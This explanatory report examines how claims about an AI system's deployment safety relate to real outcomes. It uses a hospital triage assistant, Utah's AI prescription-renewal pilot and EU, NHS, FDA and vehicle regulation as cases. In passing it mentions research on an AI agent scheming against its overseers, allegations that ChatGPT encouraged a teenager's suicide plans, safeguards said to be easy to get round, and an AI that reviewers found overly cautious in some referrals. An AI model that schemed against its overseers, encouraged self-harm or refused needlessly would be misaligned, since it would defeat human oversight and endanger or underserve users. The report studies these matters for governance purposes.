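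These answers don't settle how much blame a distant supplier deserves. Saeri and colleagues think that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data won't resolve them. Courts and legislators may have to. The vendor and the hospital can still agree before launch on who will watch for each factor and who will act on it. If they can't name someone for a factor, they still have time to fix that gap.

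## How can evidence about a system be turned into a claim about outcomes?

To turn the vendor's error rate into a number of patients harmed, the medical director has to trace the triage assistant's mistakes through the department and work out how often somebody catches them. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose 100,000 patients arrive each year and 5,000 of them are urgent. The assistant misses 2% of the urgent patients, which is 100 people. Nurses catch 80% of these misses, so 20 people wait when they shouldn't, and a quarter of them, five people, come to harm. Without the assistant, nurses miss 1% of urgent patients, which is 50 people, and a quarter of them, 12.5 on average, come to harm. The assistant misses twice as many urgent patients as nurses working alone, but fewer patients come to harm with it because nurses catch most of its misses.

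If the nurses come to rely on the assistant and catch only half of its misses, 50 people are still missed and 12.5 are harmed, the same as before the hospital bought it. If they catch 30%, 17.5 are harmed, though the software is the same in all three cases.

As a formula:

patients harmed = N × u × m × (1 − c) × h

| Term | Value in the example | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| N, patients per year | 100,000 | Hospital |
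| u, share who are urgent | 5% | Hospital |
| m, share of urgent patients the assistant misses | 2% | Vendor, on its own test data; hospital, on its own patients |
| c, share of misses that staff catch | 80% | Hospital only, once nurses use the assistant |
| h, share of uncaught patients who come to harm | 25% | Hospital only, by following patients up |

Without the assistant, the number harmed is N × u × m₀ × h, where m₀ is the 1% that nurses miss on their own. Again, only the hospital can measure m₀. If h is the same in both cases, the assistant reduces harm only when m × (1 − c) is less than m₀, so c must be greater than 1 − m₀/m, which here is 50%. If the vendor cut the assistant's miss rate, m, to 1.25%, nurses would need to catch just over 20% of its misses.

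Engineers use a similar calculation for self-driving cars. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) multiplies how often a traffic scenario occurs by the chance of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then adds up the results for all scenarios. The developer of a driverless car can estimate most of this itself, using driving data and simulations, because no person, such as a nurse, has to act on the system's output.

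Adding up separate scenarios would also help the hospital. Suppose 60 of the 100 misses are infections, of which nurses catch 90%, and 40 are heart attacks, of which they catch 65%. The overall catch rate is still 80%, but 14 of the 20 patients the nurses don't catch are having heart attacks.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If the assistant wrongly rated 5% of the other 95,000 patients as urgent, 4,750 extra people would join the urgent queue and everyone in it would wait longer. The formula also assumes that nurses never lower a correct urgent rating. If they lowered 1% of the 4,900 correct urgent ratings, another 49 people would wait, more than the 20 in the original calculation. The formula also leaves out people the assistant never assessed, such as those who see the queue and go home.

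### Assumptions that come with the product

The vendor can't measure the catch rate at a hospital it has never visited, but it can state the catch rate its safety claim depends on. It should also tell the hospital its other assumptions, for example that all patients are adults and that a triage nurse works every shift. For each assumption, the hospital needs to know what would show that it no longer holds.

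Frontier developers don't generally give their customers a safety case they could take such assumptions from. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working near people. They chose to study the risk that the agent would scheme against its overseers, because Google DeepMind had already provided a possible safety case for that problem. They recommend looking for "felicitous falsehoods" (simplifications that aren't strictly true) and asking whether each is true enough for the decision. For example, "nurses catch 80% of misses" might be true on average but badly wrong at four in the morning.

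Somebody must keep checking that the listed assumptions are true. In the American health system that Wells and colleagues describe, the manager responsible for an AI tool must regularly attest that staff still use it as approved, that the data and workflow haven't changed substantially, that it is delivering the expected benefits, and that no new risks or regulatory concerns have appeared. This takes little effort and should catch obvious changes. But the manager is also the person who asked for the tool, and she may not notice if nurses gradually check it less carefully.

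### Recording without acting

Before nurses use the assistant, the hospital can run a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the assistant rates every arriving patient but staff don't see the ratings. An NHS study, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran AI on chest X-rays this way. Researchers later reviewed the hidden results and used them to choose settings and prepare the safety case that DCB0160 requires of the deployer.

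A silent trial is especially useful for triage because the nurses still work without the assistant. The hospital can measure the assistant's and the nurses' miss rates on the same patients, and how often both miss the same patient. If nurses correctly rated 90 of the 100 patients whom the assistant missed, the hospital can hope for them to catch roughly 90% of the assistant's misses at best. The real rate will probably be lower, because nurses will see the assistant's low rating before they decide.

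The main limitation of a silent trial is that it can't show what happens when clinicians use the tool. The X-ray study's design removed any risk of automation bias during the trial, so the study couldn't measure it. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes a similar point about workload: a silent trial can test accuracy and technical reliability on new cases, but it can't directly show that the tool saves pathologists time.

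*AI as an intervention* suggests using silent trials to measure an outcome closely related to the one that matters. For triage, this could be whether a patient whom the assistant rated low needed intensive care within a day. Measuring this is better than comparing the assistant's ratings with a nurse's opinion, but it still doesn't show what would have happened if staff had followed the rating. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review that found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide variation in how researchers conduct and report them, so a buyer who hears that a tool "passed its silent trial" should ask what the trial measured.

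### Prescription renewals in Utah

In a staged release, a deployer starts with few users and close supervision, then relaxes the supervision if the results are good. Utah began one in January 2026 with an AI system that renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs, made by the company Doctronic. The system asks patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, then approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

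Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which also includes the state's licensing division as a party, sets out three phases of doctors' review for prescription renewals by Doctronic's AI. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals before the pharmacy receives them, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must report monthly on how many requests the AI approves and how often doctors agree with it. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns about. In later phases, it must also report how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, how satisfied patients are, and how long renewals take.

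Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Reviewers thought 31% of the AI's referrals to a doctor for clinical reasons were overly cautious.

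The 91% is the more informative figure. The second doctor saw only cases where the first had objected, so the extra review could only raise the agreement rate. In a fairer check, the second doctor would also review some cases that the first had approved. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Disagreements between the AI and the doctors carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. These results are encouraging, but a doctor was authorising every prescription at the time, so they are evidence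 about the AI and a doctor together. In the third phase, at least 90% of renewals will have no such review.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which nobody had consulted beforehand, called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was a controlled test and that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. A refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, but a reviewer who sees only what the AI asked may miss this too.

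Doctronic answers in its proposal to the state that clinicians already renew many prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI may ask patients more questions than they get now. The board's concern is still a good one, but it also applies to ordinary care. To settle the matter, Utah would have to compare patients in the pilot with similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions as usual, for example by checking both groups' blood pressure a year later.

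Staged release limits how many people a bad system can hurt before somebody notices. It fails if the system or the supervision changes between stages. Doctronic's co-founder said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, but the 91% figure would then apply to an earlier version. Fierce Healthcare also reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, whereas the draft agreement requires a review of every case. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state's experiment included three more companies by October.

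### Early warnings

Counting harmed patients is a slow way to detect a fall in the catch rate. Even a fall to 30% would be hard to detect from a single year's count, because a hospital that averages 12.5 harmed patients a year would have 18 or more in about one year in twelve by chance.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* recommends safety performance indicators, which are measures that the developer ties to particular claims in the safety case. Some are lagging indicators, such as crashes, and others are leading indicators, such as near misses, which people can investigate before anyone gets hurt, as they already do in aviation. Near misses also provide evidence faster because they are more common than injuries. The triage assistant, for example, has 80 caught mistakes a year for every five patients harmed.

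But caught mistakes also become rarer when nurses stop checking. In this example, they fall from 80 to 30 while harm more than triples. To learn the catch rate, the director also has to find the mistakes nobody caught, perhaps by reviewing the records of patients who later got worse.

Monitoring only what is easiest to count can miss safety problems. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a trial of AI note-taking across 8,527 patient visits that measured how long clinicians spent on notes and how burnt out they felt, but not whether the notes were accurate. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers monitor changes in the system's performance while the organisations that use it monitor clinical work, but warns that the two groups may be unable to combine their data.

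*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

An early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it, and people who are used to a system can usually find a reason to keep using it a little longer. The hospital should therefore set its stopping threshold before it sees any results, as with the criteria for release.

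The hospital could base its threshold on the 50% catch rate at which the assistant stops reducing harm. Suppose it adds 40 invented patients with wrong ratings to training exercises each month, and pauses the assistant if nurses catch fewer than 24. If the true catch rate were 80%, the hospital would almost never pause the assistant. If the rate had fallen to 50%, it would do so in about 87% of months. The exercises may overestimate the catch rate, however, because nurses may check more carefully in an exercise than on a busy night.

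Utah's agreement with Doctronic lets either side end the pilot at any time, but its list of benchmarks has no pass marks. The state was stricter with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both have missed the first target, though the two pilots cover different drugs and may count agreement differently.

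Legion's first threshold allows at most four disagreements. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 3% would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing, but it would almost certainly fail the second stage, where it would average 30 disagreements and the limit is nine. This is a good argument for having both stages. However, doctors also disagree with one another, so a very high target may pressure reviewers to approve doubtful cases.

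Checking too often, by contrast, leads to false alarms. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good system has a 93% chance of triggering at least one in a year. Staff may then start to ignore the threshold. Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to use statistical tests that are designed for continuous monitoring and need few cases with known answers, because experts have to spend time establishing those answers.

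### Revising the safety case

A safety case is well suited to connecting this evidence. McDermid and colleagues explain that in many industries engineers start the case early and develop it throughout a system's life, though they have traditionally examined updates less closely than the first release. The main claim in the triage assistant's case might be that the assistant harms fewer patients than nurses working alone. The vendor's tests would support the miss rate, and the hospital's exercises would support the catch rate. If the catch rate drops below 50%, the claim is no longer justified, and the hospital can see which part of the argument failed.

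A revised safety case can still mislead people. The people who maintain it may weaken the claim each time the evidence gets worse, so that the assistant always passes, or they may stop updating it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in routine practice. Nobody can yet say how often a safety case has led a hospital to switch off an AI model.

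### When the evidence would come too late

Some harms are too rare or too severe for anyone to responsibly wait for outcome data. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* explains why more testing may not solve this. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange event on the road, each of which happens on average once in 100 million miles. After 100 million miles of data collection, about 370 of them will not have appeared. Cars will still encounter one of those 370 about once every 270,000 miles.

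The paper proposes that developers test as much as is practical, follow sound engineering practice, and deploy when they reasonably expect the system to be safe enough, even if they can't be highly confident. In return, they must monitor it much more strictly, investigate every incident, and fix problems without waiting for several deaths. They must not lower the initial standard just because an update can fix bugs later. This approach is reasonable for a small fleet, where a mistake might injure a few people before engineers correct it, but it doesn't work for a harm such as an engineered epidemic, because the first failure could be catastrophic.

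For harms like that, developers have to work on the earlier links in the chain. They can keep the system out of the most dangerous situations, as Utah did by excluding controlled substances. Legion's system must also hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. These limits reduce the possible harm without anyone having to measure it first.

Developers can also test each safeguard separately. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000. But McDermid and colleagues warn about common mode failures, where systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a design. If half the attempts that get past the first safeguard also get past the second, both will fail once in 200. Testers can measure how often both fail by attacking the two safeguards together. They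 still can't test how often someone will try, or how much damage a successful attempt would do, so for the worst harms the claim about outcomes remains a forecast.

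## How do laws and standards divide responsibility for the two?

Most laws and standards that cover AI systems require a claim about deployment safety, usually from the developer and before anyone relies on the system. Outcomes matter later, when someone must report an injury, recall a product or pay compensation. If a triage assistant contributed to a patient's death, the vendor's and the hospital's obligations would depend largely on the country.

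### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or the triage of emergency patients. AI is also high-risk in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must identify its hazards and judge the residual risk acceptable, for each hazard and overall. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stay alert to automation bias. After the sale, the provider must collect data on how the system performs and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died.

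The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign people with the training and authority to oversee it. If following the instructions seems to create a risk, the deployer must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. A public hospital would have to write down how its staff will use the triage assistant, which groups of patients it could harm, and what the hospital will do if that happens. This assessment is the closest the Act comes to requiring a claim about outcomes, but it is only a forecast, and the hospital doesn't have to compare the assistant with nurses working alone.

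If patients come to harm, the authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw the system, even if it meets every requirement in the Act. Most of these duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if a company breaches them. The fine is for the breach rather than the injury, and none of it goes to the patient.

Few of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A triage assistant that is also a medical device could belong to both groups. The Omnibus says the assistant's provider should follow the medical device assessment procedure, but the article that sets the dates doesn't say which date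 applies.

If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of the assistant before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private hospital could go on buying the old design indefinitely, and the vendor would have a reason to put off a major improvement.

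The duty to train staff already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must "take measures to support" that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) adds that national authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though in practice enforcement must wait until each country sets up its authority.

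### When the hospital becomes the provider

A deployer can unintentionally take on the provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If a hospital used a general-purpose chatbot to rank emergency patients, it would become the provider of a high-risk system, with the same duties as a vendor of triage software.

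The chatbot's developer would no longer count as the provider of that particular system, but it would have to help the new provider. The European Union's Omnibus defines this help as supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving the new provider access for testing. The developer doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, which would probably take only one sentence in its terms of use. The hospital would then be responsible for a model it couldn't inspect, although it would have had a warning.

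A vendor that builds its assistant on another company's language model is in a better position, because the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The authorities can fine them if they don't. The agreement could give vendors some of the evidence that, according to Barrett and colleagues, frontier developers don't currently provide. How much they get will depend on its terms, and a small vendor has little bargaining power with a frontier developer.

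### Paying for a defective product

Compensation for injured people comes under a different law, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

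Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claim needs both a defect and a bad outcome. An assistant that misses every heart attack that starts as jaw pain is probably defective, but nobody can claim until somebody gets hurt. If a very good assistant makes one unlucky mistake, a badly hurt patient may still have no claim, because people may not be entitled to expect perfection. The directive also says that a product isn't defective just because a better one exists.

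Most patients have no means of proving a fault in software, so the directive eases their burden of proof. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product is defective if the company refuses or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the injury.

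The delay to the AI Act makes this help less useful at first. A patient harmed by the triage assistant in early 2027 can't argue that the vendor broke the Act's high-risk duties, because those duties won't apply yet. She may still be able to rely on the rules for medical devices.

Under the directive, if a software defect and a nurse's mistake together caused the injury, the vendor's liability to the patient is not reduced, though national law may let the vendor recover some of the money from the hospital. The developer of a defective component, which could be the language model inside the assistant, may also be liable. The hospital usually isn't liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the product. A patient who thinks the hospital cut too many nurses has to sue it under national law and will generally have to prove fault.

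The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination or loss of privacy on their own. If the assistant makes patients from one ethnic group wait longer but none of them gets worse, they have no claim under the directive. But under the AI Act, a breach of their fundamental rights can be a serious incident that the provider must report.

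### Two safety cases in the NHS

The English standards for health software are the clearest working example of divided responsibility. DCB0129 requires the software's manufacturer to write a safety case, and DCB0160 requires the hospital that deploys it to write one too. Each must also appoint a clinical safety officer to oversee the work.

The supplier's safety case is supposed to help the hospital write its own. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, which sets requirements for suppliers in its central assurance process, says their documents must be good enough for the buyer to make an informed risk assessment. The supplier submits a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log, and NHS England's clinical safety group then decides whether to authorise release.

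NHS England calls DCB0129 and DCB0160 mandatory, but the law only requires health bodies to "have regard to" them. A hospital must therefore consider the standards but may be able to justify departing from them. Parliament has strengthened the law so that, since July 2025, such standards can impose a duty to comply, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England explains that the current versions of the two standards, which date from 2018, still carry only the duty to have regard. Future revisions will probably use the new powers.

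NHS England is revising its digital clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160. Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reported that the risks of AI were one reason for the review, which began in December 2024. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. The earlier focus groups all wanted the requirements to stay mandatory and concluded that no existing standard could replace them. They widely supported stricter rules for high-risk products and more flexibility for the rest.

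The focus groups also considered current enforcement insufficient and wanted clearer consequences for organisations that don't comply. If patients do badly, the safety cases may help investigators identify which assumption failed, but the standards do little to hold anyone responsible. An injured patient would normally have to sue for negligence.

### Clearance by the FDA

In the United States, the FDA's requirements depend on how a device reaches the market. Most AI devices get clearance, which requires the developer to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The highest-risk devices need approval, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, usually based on clinical studies.

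Clearance involves comparing a new device with another device, rather than with care that uses no device. A new triage tool could therefore get clearance because it performs like an older tool, without anyone showing that either has helped patients.

Some software needs no clearance because Congress excluded certain tools that give clinicians recommendations, provided that the clinicians can check the reasons for themselves. A triage assistant might not qualify if a nurse with thirty people waiting has no time to check them.

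Once a device is in use, the FDA relies heavily on reports of harm. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules work only if somebody suspects the device, so if everyone blames a patient's death on crowding, nobody will report the software even if it contributed.

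The FDA can order studies of some devices after they go on sale, but it doesn't routinely require developers to measure patients' outcomes. This is one reason so few AI health tools come with a surveillance plan. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

The FDA already lets a developer submit a plan for updates that says which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without another review. This should let the developer correct faults faster, though the tests in the plan may measure accuracy without measuring what happens to patients.

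A device's route to market can also affect whether its manufacturer is liable for injuries. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that FDA clearance generally doesn't block claims for damages under state law that challenge a device's safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that FDA approval blocks most such claims. A strong finding of deployment safety can therefore protect a manufacturer from paying for a bad outcome. The argument for this protection is that a jury looking at one injured patient may give too little weight to the patients the device has helped. But it can leave the injured patient without compensation for harm from a risk that the FDA accepted on her behalf.

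### Careful and competent drivers

Car regulators also use "safety" inconsistently. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) examined the rules of the United Nations, the EU, Germany and the UK. None of them gives a general definition of safety or risk.

The UN and EU rules define unreasonable risk as an overall risk to people in the vehicle and other road users that is higher than with a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must show before approval that its system is free of such risk. This is a claim about deployment, but it includes a comparison with a human driver. Nolte and colleagues point out that the rules don't clearly specify which harms count, so it is unclear how manufacturers should handle harms that don't show up in accident statistics.

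The German rules contradict themselves. One provision prohibits automated vehicles from endangering anyone's life or limb, and another requires the authorities to revoke a permit if they can't rule out such a danger. Taken literally, this would ban every automated car, and every human driver if the same rule applied to them. Yet other provisions allow the ordinary risk of local traffic. The rules also require a vehicle to be as safe as human drivers in one provision and safer in another. Nolte and colleagues warn that manufacturers may need court cases to find out what the rules mean.

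The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. The first is that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The second is that road safety in Great Britain will be better with these vehicles than it would otherwise be. A fleet could achieve the first aim but not the second if its passengers would otherwise have taken the train, because their trips would add traffic to the roads.

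The second aim is a claim about outcomes that specifies a population and a comparator. The government, not the manufacturer, is responsible for it, and must monitor how automated vehicles perform on the roads and publish a report every year.

The Act also divides the driver's old responsibilities among several parties:

- The **authorised self-driving entity**, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must make sure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally.
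- A **licensed operator** is responsible for journeys with nobody in the vehicle who could take over, and must detect and deal with problems.
- The **user-in-charge**, a person who may have to take over, can't generally be prosecuted for how the car drives itself but must respond when it asks for help.

One company could be both the authorised entity and the operator, just as Waymo is both developer and deployer. If vehicles don't meet the standard, the government can fine the company or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. It can also send inspectors to investigate an incident, but their purpose is to prevent another one, not to decide who was to blame.

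An earlier law, from 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the fault lay in the software, a sensor or the operator's control room. Of the arrangements here, this one probably deals best with the problem of each party blaming another, and nothing about it is specific to cars.

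In 2025 the UK government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The detailed rules will matter a lot, because different regulators could take "careful and competent" to mean quite different crash rates.

American manufacturers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts mainly after it finds a defect. The industry's voluntary standards also use different tests. Koopman and Widen explain that companies that follow ISO 26262, the main standard for car electronics, typically check that no single hazard creates an unreasonable risk, and don't have to add the risks together. A hundred small risks could each pass and still be too much in total. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding them up, but it lets whoever writes the safety case decide what "safe" means.

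### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts usually start with the harm and ask who should pay for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia held the deployer, Air Canada, responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow this.

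Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

A customer had relied on information on the airline's website and lost money, so the tribunal didn't need to know who had built the chatbot or how well it had done in tests. A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply to many businesses that use chatbots to deal with customers. It applies less well to the hospital, because a nurse stands between the triage assistant and the patient.

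### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known case against a developer is still undecided. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his plans and helped him carry them out, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from one of the organisations representing the family. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

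In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that it caused the death and argued that the teenager had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. This defence is based on intended use, like Amazon's reply to the ACLU. It is weaker if the company could have foreseen the misuse, and OpenAI had good reason to expect that unhappy teenagers would talk to its chatbot.

No court has decided whether the family's allegations are true. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, grouped the case with eleven others against OpenAI so that one judge could manage them, and paused them all until that judge was appointed. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that about two dozen such lawsuits had been filed, that lawyers expected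 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

Strict liability applies to products, so courts have to decide early whether a chatbot is one. According to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability The Next Wave of Litigation* (2026), the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another case about a teenager's suicide, treated a mass-marketed chatbot app as a product and let claims against a company further up the supply chain proceed. The court was deciding only whether the case could go forward, so it made no finding on whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

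If the Raines' case gets that far, they will have to connect ChatGPT's design to the outcome. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains their argument that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The first plaintiffs to ask for the cases to be grouped also blamed particular features, including its memory of personal details, human manner and flattery. A jury could accept that these features were dangerous and still doubt that they caused a particular death. ChatGPT might also have contributed to the death even though its design met a reasonable standard.

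On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also allege that some of its safeguards were easy to get round and that the age ratings it claimed for its app helped create a false impression of safety. Florida brought a similar case in June, so courts in nine states may now have to decide what OpenAI's customers could reasonably take "safe" to mean, and they may disagree.

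Such cases depend on what a company said as well as what its product did. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act goes further and makes it a crime to give false or misleading information about a vehicle's safety, though a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions.

### What nobody has to show

| Regime | What someone must show | Who must show it, and when | What can happen if people are harmed |
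|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Residual risk is acceptable; some deployers must also forecast harm to rights | Provider before sale; deployer before first use | Incident reports, orders to correct or withdraw the system, fines for breaches |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect caused damage | Injured person, afterwards | The manufacturer pays |
| NHS standards | Clinical risk is acceptable | Manufacturer before release; hospital before use | Little under the standards; patients can sue for negligence |
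| FDA | The device is equivalent to an existing one, or reasonably safe and effective | Developer, before marketing | Injury reports and recalls; lawsuits, though approval blocks many of them |
| UN and EU vehicle rules | The vehicle is no riskier than one with a competent, careful driver | Manufacturer, before approval | The authorities can restrict or withdraw approval |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The vehicle is at least as safe as careful, competent drivers | Authorised entity, before and during use | The insurer pays; the government can fine the company or suspend its authorisation |
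| US vehicle rules | The vehicle meets federal standards | Manufacturer, by its own certification | Investigation and recall for defects |

Only the British driving law aims to make outcomes for a whole population better than they would otherwise have been. None of the medical rules requires a hospital to measure a baseline before it starts using an AI tool, and incident-reporting duties apply only when someone suspects the system.

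A hospital can fill some of these gaps by contract, for instance by agreeing with the vendor to share data on all patients' outcomes, not just reported incidents. A large hospital group could probably get such terms. A small hospital with one nurse at night needs them more, but it may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.
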